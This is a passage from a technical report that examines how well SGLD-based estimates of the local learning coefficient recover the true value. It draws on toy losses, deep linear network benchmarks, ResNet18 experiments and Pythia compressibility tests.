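density of y ∝ exp(−γ(y − 1)²/2) / √(2nβy⁴ + γ)

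Without the Gaussian factor, the density would grow like 1/y² towards the origin, because the valley is wider in x there. At γ = 1 the Gaussian is too weak to prevent this, so most exact samples lie close to the origin. Numerical integration gives an equilibrium estimate of 0.25, half the correct value for w*.

A chain with a budget of 0.001 stays within about 0.1 of y = 1. In the x direction, where the curvature is close to 2, it has far more time than it needs to relax, and it gives the correct estimate, 0.50. Reaching the origin would take an average budget of about 0.7, or 35 million steps at a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The published runs at that step size had 50,000 steps.

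There is no ridge along this valley, so the chain is not quasi-stationary around w* in any useful sense. It would leave a region around (0, 1) about as soon as it had spread through that region. The loss trace is level because x has equilibrated and y moves too slowly to change the average loss.

| Loss and starting point | λ at w* | Equilibrium, γ = 1 | Equilibrium, γ = 10 | Equilibrium, γ = 100 | Chain, εT = 0.001, γ = 1 |
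|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y² from (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| x²y⁴ from (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A stronger pull (larger γ) makes the estimate worse at the crossing and better in the widening valley. No value of γ in the table is best for both, and a network may contain both kinds of structure.

In the valley, even γ = 10 only delays the problem. For any fixed γ, the equilibrium estimate still tends to ¼ as nβ grows, because the Gaussian reduces the weight of the region near the origin only by a constant factor. At γ = 10 and nβ = 31 million, the estimate would already have fallen from 0.44 to about 0.37.

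These examples also complicate the test of running a chain ten times longer. At the crossing, the longer run would raise the reading from 0.06 to roughly 0.3, revealing the error. In the valley, it would leave the reading at 0.50. A run a thousand times longer would usually reach the origin and lower the reading, but the later value would be the wrong one. A change with chain length therefore shows that the shorter chain was not at equilibrium, but not which reading is closer to λ.

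### What sets the region a chain samples

In the widening valley, the chain stays local because it is short, even though γ fails to confine it. This may answer, in one simple case, Hitchcock and Hoogland's question about the "effective support" of SGLD chains. They suggest that convergence might be provable for bounded parameter spaces, but note that such a proof would not explain their results, because nothing in their experiments confines the chain to a bounded space.

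The effective support depends on the chain's path as well as on each curvature at w*, because moving along one direction in a network changes the curvature in others, as y changes the curvature in x in both examples. If the directions did not interact, the loss would keep a relaxed chain within about 1/√(nβh) of w* in a direction of curvature h. In a flat direction, the chain would be limited by how far it can diffuse during the run or by the pull toward w*, whichever is tighter. Ridges many times higher than 1/(nβ) would keep it from reaching the regions behind them.

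The chain's distance from w* also depends on the number of weights. In the ResNet18 runs, an unconstrained weight moves by only about 0.024, but if most of the 11 million weights are nearly free, the chain still ends about 80 units from w* in Euclidean distance. Under the localized posterior at γ = 1, it would be about 3,300 units away. The short chain is much more local than that, but whether 80 units is local for the network depends on how the effects of millions of small changes combine.

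A chain's reading approximates λ only if its effective support is neither too small nor too large. At the crossing, the chain has to spread well beyond the natural width of about (nβ)^(−1/4), or 0.06, for its reading to reflect the exponent. In the valley, it has to stop well short of the more degenerate point 1 unit away. A spread of 0.3 would therefore work reasonably well for both examples. This corresponds to a budget of about 0.1, a hundred times the published one.

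No theorem guarantees that a network has such a window, or that one window works for all its directions. If one exists, the reading should change only slowly over a wide range of εT. But slow change is not sufficient evidence of a window, because the reading can also be steady when the chain is far too short to detect some of the curved directions.

### Chains that find a lower loss

Apart from noise in the losses, an estimate is negative when the chain finds parameters with lower loss than w*. This can happen because w* is not a minimum and the chain descends from it, or because w* is a local minimum but the chain leaves its neighbourhood and enters a region of lower loss.

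For a chain that starts on a slope, the early readings follow from the gradient g and the Hessian H at w*. With full gradients and small steps, the reading after t steps is about

½ · nβ · εt · (Tr(H) − nβ|g|²)

The first term is the trace formula from the quadratic case, and the second is the descent along the slope. The reading starts out negative if nβ|g|² exceeds Tr(H), so a small gradient can make it negative when nβ is in the thousands.

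Stopping early also limits the error here. On a purely linear loss, a short chain reaches only a fraction γεt/2 of the negative equilibrium estimate that Cai calculated. In the ResNet18 runs, that fraction is 0.0003.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) reports negative estimates of the local learning coefficient. A physics-informed network learns to satisfy a differential equation, here one for heat flow. Its loss is the mean square of the residual, the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation. Barajas-Solano sampled the localized posterior at γ = 1 with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which avoids SGLD's minibatch and step-size errors by using full gradients and correcting for its step size. Each estimate used two chains and a fixed set of 256 points.

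The estimates settled at about 9.5 across three batch sizes and two learning rates. They were smaller at early checkpoints, and Barajas-Solano warns that such early estimates can be negative because the network has not yet reached a minimum.

The results also depended on σ, the assumed standard deviation of the residuals. The loss in the estimator is the squared residual divided by 2σ², so lowering σ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the loss by 10,000. At σ = 0.01 the estimates were often negative, and Barajas-Solano rejected that value. At σ = 0.1 the estimates were slightly higher than at σ = 1, the value used for the main results.

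A bound explains much of this pattern. A squared residual cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot be lower than −nβ times the loss at w*. With 256 points, nβ is about 46. One trained network had a mean squared residual of 1.85 × 10⁻⁵. If the residual on the 256 fixed points is similar, the lowest possible estimate is about −0.0004 at σ = 1, −0.04 at σ = 0.1 and −4 at σ = 0.01. The absence of negative estimates at σ = 1 is therefore no evidence that w* is a minimum, because a trained network can hardly produce one at that setting even if w* is not a minimum.

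Choosing σ = 1 therefore did not remove the problem that appeared at σ = 0.01. By the paper's own criterion, σ only had to exceed about 0.003, so 0.01 was acceptable until the estimates turned out negative.

A negative estimate can occur because w* is not a minimum, which is what Barajas-Solano infers, or because the sampler leaves a true local minimum and reaches a lower valley nearby despite the Gaussian pull. An SGLD loss trace can help distinguish the two cases. If the chain starts on a slope, the loss tends to fall below the baseline from the first steps, whereas if the chain crosses a ridge, the loss usually stays level for a while and then drops.

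A chain that finds a lower loss can give an estimate that is too low but still positive. If the chain settles in a region where the lowest loss is Δ below the loss at w*, it gives roughly that region's own estimate minus nβΔ. At an nβ of 4,600, a drop of 0.01 subtracts 46. A researcher would probably discard an estimate that fell from 20 to −26, but could easily miss the error in one that fell from 1,000 to 954.

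Errors of this second kind can remain even after discarding negative estimates, as Lau and colleagues did with ResNet18, or discarding chains with too many samples below the baseline. With an estimate of 1,000, the noise raises the average loss by about 0.22, which hides a drop of 0.01. A more sensitive check would be to run ordinary gradient descent on the full training set from the chain's last position and compare the final loss with the loss at w*. If the final loss is lower, the baseline was not the minimum of the region the chain had sampled.

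## Tests on networks whose learning coefficient is known

So far the exact values of λ have come from losses with a few variables. Deep linear networks allow the same comparison with up to 100 million weights, because mathematicians have worked out their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues, Furman and Lau, and Hitchcock and Hoogland all tested SGLD on them. Their results are the best evidence that a chain can recover λ in a large network, but they also show that plain SGLD underestimates λ at one kind of minimum.

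### Where the exact values come from

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N matrices W_1, …, W_N in turn. Suppose the correct output is the input multiplied by a matrix B. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, the excess loss is the sum of the squared entries of W_N ⋯ W_2W_1 − B. The optimal weights are then those for which W_N ⋯ W_2W_1 = B.

Aoyagi's formula for λ is complicated, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) found in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ is half the codimension of the set of optimal weights. The codimension is the total number of weights minus the dimension of the set, or roughly the number of independent directions that lead out of it.

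The value depends on the rank r of B, which is the number of independent directions in its output. If every layer has the same width d, Aoyagi's formula reduces to

λ = ½ · r(2d − r) + [ (N + 1)(d − r)² + a(N − a) ] / (4N)

where a is the remainder when d − r is divided by N. With one layer this gives d²/2, half the number of weights, as it should for a non-degenerate minimum.

For a small case, take two 2 × 2 matrices and let B be zero. Then N = 2, d = 2, r = 0 and a = 0, so λ = 3 · 4/8 = 3/2. Counting dimensions gives the same answer. The network has eight weights, and its optimal set, where W₂W₁ = 0, consists of three pieces:

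- W₁ is zero and W₂ is arbitrary. This piece has dimension 4 and codimension 4.
- W₂ is zero and W₁ is arbitrary. The codimension is again 4.
- Both matrices have rank at most 1, and W₂ sends every output of W₁ to zero. A rank-1 matrix W₁ has three free parameters, and W₂ then has two, so the dimension is 5 and the codimension is 3.

The global learning coefficient, which is the lowest λ of any optimal point, is half the smallest codimension, or 3/2. Other optimal points can have a higher λ. For example, if W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible, only the first piece passes through the point, so λ there is 2.

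### Random networks of up to 100 million weights

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes. For each network, they drew the number of layers and the width of every layer at random, and drew the weights from a standard normal distribution. They reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. They used the network's own outputs as labels, so w* was an exact minimum. They tuned the sampler once per size class, and used γ = 1 and batches of 500 examples throughout.

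The last column of the table adds the curvature above which a chain with these settings diverges on a quadratic loss, 4/(εnβ).

| Weights | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Runs reported | Diverges above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 | 920 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 | 920 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 | 550 |
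| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 | 1,100 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 | 2,800 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 | 2,800 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values across all six classes. Lau and colleagues show the relative errors only in plots and call the estimates accurate. They repeated the test at minima found by 50,000 steps of gradient descent, and the agreement was just as good. This is reassuring because nobody knows the exact minimum of a real network.

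Only 54 runs remain in the largest class. Lau and colleagues attribute this number to their computing budget and to runs that failed because the chain diverged, but they do not separate the two causes. Chains diverge where the loss is steepest, so the remaining runs may over-represent networks that are easy to sample.

The published description of the weights also seems incomplete. Lau and colleagues drew each input uniformly from −10 to 10, with a variance of about 33. In a two-layer network of width 500 with standard normal weights, the steepest curvature would then be around 133,000 if the loss is half the squared error. This is more than forty times the highest limit in the table, and in a ten-layer network the excess would be many orders of magnitude larger under any usual definition of the loss. They must have rescaled the weights or the loss, so the curvatures of the networks they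 tested are unknown.

### A comparison with a lower bound

Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, but the chain starts at one particular minimum. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not expect λ to vary much between the minima of a deep linear network, though they say they are not certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the global coefficient used for comparison is only a lower bound on the correct value.

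The gap between the local and global learning coefficients can be calculated in simple cases. In a two-layer network, the random procedure reduces the rank of exactly one matrix about half the time. If both matrices are d × d and the other one is invertible, the loss is non-degenerate in the low-rank matrix, and the local coefficient λ is exactly d²/2. If the low-rank matrix has rank d/2, the global coefficient is about 0.47d², or 6 percent lower. The gap grows to 25 percent as the rank approaches zero. An estimate that matched Aoyagi's value for the global coefficient at such a point would be too low by that amount, but the plot would show it as correct.

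The test can therefore rule out large errors but not the moderate underestimates one would expect from a chain that is too short.

Furman and Lau (2024) describe the same construction of random networks and report the same result, so their study is not an independent replication. They explain that the test was needed because the original version of the method had recovered known coefficients only in models with two parameters. For larger models, the only evidence was that repeated runs agreed. Furman and Lau wanted to establish the stronger claim that the estimator measures λ accurately. Their other checks, against full-gradient sampling and under rescaling of the weights, used small ReLU networks whose λ is unknown.

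Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training. A deep linear network that starts from very small weights learns in jumps. It lingers near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall, and the rank of its overall matrix increases from each saddle point to the next. A modified version of the estimate increased each time the training loss dropped, which fits Aoyagi's formula, where λ increases with the rank r. But there is no exact coefficient at the saddle points to compare the estimate with, and, as Furman and Lau note, the training loss already shows the jumps.

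### Minima with an exact answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided the lower-bound problem by constructing minima whose own λ they could compute. They gave all layers of a network the same width and built two kinds of minimum.

At a *special* minimum, every matrix has rank r, the lowest rank that still allows a product of rank r. Many pieces of the optimal set meet there, and λ equals the global coefficient. At a *generic* minimum, each matrix has its own random rank. To find λ there, a program lists the maximal pieces of the optimal set that pass through the point and takes half the smallest codimension. In the 2 × 2 example, the point where both matrices are zero is special. That example has no generic minima in this sense, because the program redraws the matrices until their product is nonzero.

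In both cases, the construction starts from matrices of zeros and ones, whose ranks are easy to see. Hitchcock and Hoogland then apply a random change of basis between layers, which makes the weights look less artificial without changing λ.

Special minima were available for networks of about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. Generic minima required much smaller networks, with up to about 10,000 weights, because the number of pieces to list grows too quickly. For each class of network, 100 problems were generated. Every estimate used a million examples, batches of 500, γ = 1, β = 1/log n and one chain of 50,000 steps, the first 90 percent of which were burn-in.

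### Five samplers

The benchmark compares SGLD with four variants. Two of them adapt the step size for each weight. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average v of the squared gradient of each weight and replaces ε with

ε / (√v + a small constant)

in both the gradient term and the noise. AdamSGLD does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. The other two variants, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the weights a velocity that persists from step to step, with friction to keep it in check. SGHMC uses constant friction, while SGNHT adjusts it during the run.

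The adaptive step helps with the main weakness of a short chain, which is its slow relaxation in weakly curved directions. Under plain SGLD, the relaxation rate of a direction is proportional to its curvature h. Near equilibrium, the typical gradient in that direction is √(h/(nβ)), so dividing the step by the gradient makes the rate proportional to √h. A 10,000-fold range of curvatures produces only a 100-fold range of relaxation times. The calculation assumes that gradients are noise-free and that curved directions line up with individual weights. Curved directions rarely line up this way in a real network, so the benefit is likely to be smaller.

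At special minima, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But with plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000.

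SGLD can mismeasure individual networks even when its average error is near zero. On a quadratic loss, a large step size inflates the contribution of the steepest directions, while a short run misses part of the contribution of the flattest. These errors have opposite signs, so they cancel at some step size. If SGLD is accurate only when the step size is just below the point of divergence, where the inflation is greatest, some of its apparent accuracy may come from this cancellation.

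The next table compares the two kinds of minimum in the smallest networks. For each sampler, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size that gave the most accurate estimates on average.

| Sampler | Generic minima | Special minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, and more variable |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Consistently too high | Slightly too high at most, but more variable |
| AdamSGLD | Consistently too high | Slightly too high at most, but more variable |
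| SGHMC | Accurate | Similar accuracy, but more variable |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, but more variable |

The samplers with a velocity did best overall in these small networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not test whether this holds for large networks because they have no generic minima for them. At special minima, however, the adaptive samplers overtake the samplers with a velocity as network size increases.

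The paper does not explain the overestimates at generic minima. One possible cause is a missing drift term in the two adaptive samplers. An exact sampler needs this term when its step size depends on the chain's position, but the pseudocode for both samplers omits it. Running the benchmark with the term would show whether it affects the estimates.

### Why special minima are harder

The underestimate at special minima is what one would expect from a chain too short to explore a crossing of the kind w₁²w₂². Aoyagi's formula shows how much of the learning coefficient such a chain could miss. Its first term, ½ · r(2d − r), is exactly half the number of curved directions at a special minimum. The remaining term comes from directions in which the curvature is zero but the loss still rises further out. The table, an original calculation, gives the two terms for a network of ten layers of width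 1,000, or 10 million weights.

| Rank of B | λ | Half the number of curved directions | Share of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 317,750 | 95,000 | 30% |
| 250 | 373,438 | 218,750 | 59% |
| 500 | 443,750 | 375,000 | 85% |

Hitchcock and Hoogland draw the rank of a special minimum from between 0 and d/2, so this table covers their range. An estimate that included only curved directions would be at least 15 percent too low and could miss λ entirely. At a generic minimum the matrices have higher ranks, so curved directions usually account for more of λ. Plain SGLD is thus accurate where λ comes mostly from curved directions, and too low where much of it comes from elsewhere.

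How much of the rest a chain picks up depends on the network's depth and width. In suitable coordinates, the uncurved part of the loss is the squared size of a product of N matrices, each of width d − r and each starting at zero. Once every entry has spread to variance εt, the expected value of this part is (d − r) · ((d − r)εt)^N, which grows with width and, when (d − r)εt is below 1, shrinks with depth. Multiplying it by nβ gives an initial estimate of the part's contribution to the reading. With d − r = 25, a diffusion budget εt of 0.001 and nβ = 72,382, this estimate is about 1,100 for two layers. The true contribution is only 234, so the chain has run long enough for the rising loss to limit its spread, and the formula no longer applies. For five layers the estimate is 0.02, against a true contribution of 188.

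If this account is right, the underestimates should be concentrated in the deeper networks, which could be checked by breaking down the errors by depth. A larger step size would also help, but the steep directions limit how large it can be. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that increasing the SGLD step size at special minima brought little improvement and more numerical failures.

### Correct order at smaller steps

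For many purposes it is enough to know which of two networks has the larger λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured the order preservation rate, the proportion of pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true coefficients. In the larger size classes, the adaptive samplers had high rates over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. They also ordered networks well at step sizes too small to give accurate values.

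This is plausible under the quadratic account. If a small step size leaves every chain's estimate at about the same fraction of its true λ, the estimates will still be in the right order even though they are all wrong.

The ordering task is fairly easy, however, because λ depends mostly on the width of the network. In the class of 10 million weights, λ is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so varying the width from 500 to 2,000 changes λ by a factor of about 16. The rank changes it by less than a factor of two in most of these networks. A rough calculation from the sampling ranges suggests that sorting the networks by width, without running any sampler, would put about 93 percent of the pairs in the right order.

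A good score therefore shows mainly that the estimate grows with the size of the network. But researchers usually compare checkpoints of one network, or networks of one architecture, which all have the same width. A more relevant test would fix the width and depth and vary only the ranks of the matrices.

### Attention heads

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD with its RMSProp variant in the attention-head experiment described earlier, where no exact coefficient is known. They tracked the estimate for a single head over 75,000 training steps, and the sampler changed only that head's weights.

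For the head shown, the RMSProp variant gave similar curves over training across a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD did, and its loss traces had fewer spikes.

The equilibrium estimate does not depend on the step size, so the disagreement between the SGLD curves is evidence that they are inaccurate. The RMSProp curves may also be inaccurate even though they agree. At the generic minima of deep linear networks, the same sampler gave estimates that varied little but were consistently too high, and this error was apparent only from comparison with the exact coefficients.

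### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

Furman and Lau do not claim that their result extends to nonlinear networks, and say that question cannot be answered until mathematicians can derive learning coefficients for such networks. Nonlinear networks are probably harder cases.

The most basic reason is that deep linear networks are what Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call "mildly singular", meaning that λ equals half the codimension of the optimal set. For losses in general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the optimal set of the loss x²y⁴ consists of the two axes, so half the codimension is ½, but λ at the origin is ¼. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that their own benchmark does not contain the full range of degeneracy that other models can have.

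The benchmark's construction also excludes weakly curved directions. The random changes of basis stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most √e, about 1.65, and multiplying neighbouring matrices cancels most of these factors. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, one can show that every direction at these minima has either zero curvature or a curvature of at least 2/e⁴, about 0.037, for any width and depth. A chain of 50,000 steps resolves a curvature of 0.037 once the step size exceeds about 10⁻⁸.

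A trained nonlinear network may not have such a gap. If it has many directions with curvatures of 0.001 or 0.0001, each adds ½ to λ but almost nothing to a short chain's estimate. The benchmark has no such directions, so it cannot detect this failure.

The tests also differ in gradient noise. Lau and colleagues used noise-free labels, which remove it at w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe label noise, but it must have been very small in practice. Their loss matches the stated model if each output has a noise variance of ½. Because they subtract the loss of the first minibatch as the baseline, that much noise would shift a typical estimate by about 12,500 in a network of width 30, whose true coefficient is only a few hundred. Their single-chain estimates could not have been accurate with that much noise.

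The choice of step size also favours the samplers. In the comparison of special and generic minima, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size by checking the estimates' accuracy against the known answer. The results show how each sampler performs when well tuned, but a researcher with a real network has to choose the step size without that information. A step size that is too large is easier to notice with the RMSProp variant than with AdamSGLD. Above a certain step size, the RMSProp variant's estimates jump far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights, while AdamSGLD's get worse gradually.

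A very small nonlinear network shows how a chain could pass these tests and still fail elsewhere. The loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, from the tiny neural network that Watanabe analysed, has λ = ¾ at the origin. Its optimal set consists of two lines in three dimensions, so half the codimension is 1, and the network is more degenerate than any deep linear network with the same optimal set could be. Only the direction c has any curvature at the origin. With nβ = 72,382 and γ = 1, exact samples would give an estimate of about 0.74. A chain with a diffusion budget of 0.001, the same as in the largest networks of Lau and colleagues, would give 0.50, which includes the contribution from c but almost none of the contribution from a and b.

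## Whether the estimates are sound as comparisons

Even if the absolute values are unreliable, LLC estimates might still be useful for comparing networks. On this view, if two networks get estimates of 400 and 500 with the same sampler settings, the second is probably more complex, though we learn little about the true λ of either. Lau and colleagues treat their ResNet18 estimates this way. They tune the sampler in one calibration run for each set of experiments, then keep its settings for every network and checkpoint in the set. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) present the view as a hypothesis, assuming that the settings do not distort comparisons between training steps of a single model.

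Many applications only need sound comparisons. For example, Carroll and colleagues want to know why some of their transformers first learn a general method, ridge regression, and later switch to memorised rules. They propose that training trades accuracy against complexity, and that the balance shifts over time. The proposal requires the memorising solution to have a higher λ than the general one, but the exact values don't matter.

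Even with the settings held fixed, a comparison can be unfair. On a quadratic loss, each curved direction adds some fraction of its true ½ to the estimate, and that fraction depends on both the direction's curvature and the settings. If two networks have the same mix of curvatures and differ only in the number of curved directions, their estimates are in the same proportion as their λs. This may have been the case for the deep linear networks that SGLD ranked correctly. But if the curvatures differ, the same settings give the two networks different fractions.

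### Which patterns in the data affect the estimate

Chen and Murfet treat the probabilities of each continuation given each context as a large matrix and use the singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns, called modes. Each mode pairs a group of contexts with a group of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. In the Pile, a large text dataset, one strong mode pairs contexts such as "in response" and "in order" with the continuation "to". Another pairs many contexts with a closing bracket. For the simplest patterns, in which one token always follows another, the singular value is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability 1 in 10,000 has a singular value of 0.01.

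Removing all the modes below some cutoff gives a simplified data distribution. Chen and Murfet then compare two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same injected noise, where one uses gradients from the real data and the other from the simplified data. Suppose that replacing the data changes the gradient of the loss by at most A and the loss itself by at most B throughout the region the chains visit. With a constant step size and large enough samples, they prove that the two LLC estimates very probably differ by no more than about

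nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

Q bounds the gradient of the loss in the region, and M bounds how fast the gradient changes, so no curvature there exceeds M. If A and B are small, the chain behaves almost the same on the real data as on the simplified version, and the faint modes have almost no effect on the estimate.

The theorem requires nβM to be less than γ. Chen and Murfet check this against settings they used for the language model Pythia-6.9B (nβ = 10, γ = 300 and 100 steps), which require M to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a ResNet with 270,000 parameters whose largest curvature was about 150. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit on M to 120, which they consider the right order of magnitude.

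The theorem requires nβM to be less than γ, and they do not discuss what this implies for the estimates. Under this condition, the Gaussian pull is stronger than the loss in every direction. On a quadratic loss, each direction therefore adds less than ¼ to the equilibrium estimate, instead of the ½ it contributes to λ. So the theorem applies only where the estimate is well below λ, for both the simplified distribution and the real one. It shows that the two estimates are close to each other, but not that either is close to λ.

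Since nβ multiplies both terms of the bound, raising it makes the estimate sensitive to fainter modes, which is why Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. A simple calculation made for this report shows the scale of the effect. Suppose a weight directly raises the score of one token after one context, the context makes up a fraction q of the data, and the model gives the token a probability of ½. The curvature along this weight is then q/4. At γ = 1 and nβ = 72,382, the weight adds at least ¼ to the equilibrium estimate if the context occurs more than once in 18,000 contexts. At nβ = 30, the context would have to make up 13 percent of the data for the weight to add that much.

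Comparisons are difficult because A and B depend on the model as well as the data. Chen and Murfet suggest that a network has little gradient for learning fine distinctions until it has learned the coarse ones. As training proceeds, fainter modes may therefore begin to affect the estimate even at a constant nβ. Two checkpoints measured at the same settings may correspond to different simplifications of the data. A rise in the estimate between them would still reflect something the network had learned, but not a change in one fixed quantity.

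### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

The best-known comparisons come from ResNet18 networks that Lau and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They varied one training setting at a time and used five random seeds for each value.

| Setting varied | Values | Settings held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
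| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues found similar learning-rate and batch-size results when they repeated those experiments with a momentum of 0.9. The LLC estimates differed between trained networks even though the training loss reached zero in most runs and so could not be used to tell them apart.

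The estimates clearly contain information about the networks that the final training loss does not. Their agreement with test accuracy is weaker evidence than it might seem, because in each experiment Lau and colleagues changed a setting that affects both the accuracy and the estimate. A larger learning rate, for example, could improve accuracy through one mechanism and lower the estimate through another. The batch-size runs also differ in how many times they go through the training set, which after 100,000 steps is 32 times with batches of 16 and 2,048 times with batches of 1,024.

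In a separate test on handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find wide valleys. Across 80 runs, the estimates were lower for entropy-SGD. Lau and colleagues expected this because entropy-SGD tries to minimise the same local free energy from which they derive the LLC. But wide valleys usually have low curvature, so an estimate that mostly measured sharpness would probably also be lower for entropy-SGD.

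### How a change in curvature can look like a change in λ

At the ResNet18 settings, a short chain's reading rises if either the curvature or the number of curved directions increases, so the reading alone can't show which has changed. After 3,000 steps, a direction with curvature 0.1 adds about 0.12 to the reading and one with curvature 1 adds about 0.47, although both add ½ to λ. The table applies these figures to three hypothetical networks with quadratic losses. The calculations in this part are original and unpublished.

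| Network | Curved directions | Curvature of each | λ | Reading at 3,000 steps | Reading at 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 121 | 468 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 469 | 500 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 242 | 936 |

If A and B were two checkpoints of one training run, the estimate would almost quadruple while λ stayed the same. Comparing B with C is worse, because the network with half the λ gets nearly twice the estimate. Both chains used the same settings, and repeated runs would give nearly identical numbers. Running the chains ten times longer puts B and C in the right order.

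The learning rate affects curvature directly, because gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. The limit is 400 at the lowest learning rate in the ResNet18 experiments and 10 at the highest. This limit alone would barely change the estimates, since directions of curvature 10 and 400 contribute almost equally to them. The estimates would change more if the smaller curvatures fell along with the largest ones.

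Batch normalisation could plausibly make the estimates differ between networks with the same λ. A standard ResNet18 follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales the convolution's outputs to a fixed mean and variance. Doubling the convolution's weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the loss's curvature in those weights by four. At the ResNet18 settings, this would reduce the contribution of a direction of curvature 1 from 0.47 to 0.25. λ stays the same because the rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of variables.

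SGD also tends to lengthen such weights. Because the loss does not depend on their length, the gradient g is perpendicular to the weight vector w, and a step without momentum changes the squared length from |w|² to |w|² + η²|g|². The weights can therefore only grow, and they tend to grow faster with a higher learning rate. Smaller batches have a similar effect because their noisier gradients are larger, and momentum increases the effective step size. All three changes would lower a short chain's estimate even if λ stayed the same. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates fell with each of these changes, but they do not report the lengths of the weights, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from weight growth.

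Lau and colleagues' experiments with a penalty on large weights partly test this explanation. The penalty shrinks the weights, which should raise the curvatures and therefore the estimates. But stronger penalties went with lower estimates, so growth of the weights cannot explain all of the ResNet18 results.

The penalty experiments have a different problem. Lau and colleagues trained the networks on the loss plus α|w|², with α between 0 and 0.1, but ran SGLD on the loss alone. A minimum of the penalised loss is usually not a minimum of the loss itself. In the last layer, for example, which has no batch normalisation after it, the remaining gradient is 2α times as long as the weight vector. The chain can move down this slope, which lowers the estimate by an amount that grows with α². If the last-layer weight vector has length 1, 2,000 steps at their settings would lower the estimate by about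 43 at α = 0.1, but by only 0.4 at α = 0.01. Stronger penalties would therefore go with lower estimates even if λ were the same in every network.

### The rescaling test on ReLU networks

Supporters of the estimates can reply that λ does not depend on how one parametrises the network. They can also point to a rescaling test by Lau and colleagues, in which the estimates stayed constant as the scaling factor between two layers of a small ReLU network varied over eight orders of magnitude. A measure that merely tracked curvature would fail this test. Critics have used this kind of rescaling to argue against Hessian-based measures of flatness.

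The result depends on the step sizes that Lau and colleagues set by hand for each layer. Dividing a layer by a scaling factor α multiplies its curvatures by α², so an ordinary chain soon becomes unstable as α grows. At the ResNet18 settings, a factor of about 66 is enough to make a chain diverge in a direction of curvature 1. Lau and colleagues also calculated the average loss from the full dataset instead of minibatches.

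Lau and colleagues cannot have run the formulas they printed. When a layer is divided by α, its step size must be divided by α², but the text multiplies it by α². The printed update also leaves the noise unscaled, although a correct sampler must scale the noise variance with the step size. A chain that followed the text would have diverged at one end of the range of α. Lau and colleagues also do not give γ, the strength of the Gaussian pull, for this test. At γ = 1, multiplying a layer by 10,000 has the same effect as leaving it alone and raising γ to 100 million for that layer, which would suppress most of its contribution. The constant result suggests that they used almost no pull or rescaled it along with the weights.

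Nobody knows which rescaling separates two checkpoints of a real network, so nobody can adjust the step sizes for it. Suppose one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold. At the ResNet18 settings, the amount that a direction of curvature 1 entirely in the first layer adds to the estimate would fall from 0.47 to 0.014. For a direction of curvature 0.1 in the second layer, it would rise from 0.12 to 0.50.

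The RMSProp variant of SGLD would correct part of the problem. If a layer's weights are divided by α, its gradients are multiplied by α, so the variant divides the step size by α, but full compensation requires dividing it by α². Repeating the rescaling test with this sampler, without manual adjustment, would be more informative about current practice.

### Compressibility of the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check that works on large language models. They reasoned that a network with a low λ should tolerate more damage to its weights, because many nearby settings of those weights give almost the same loss. They tested this on checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

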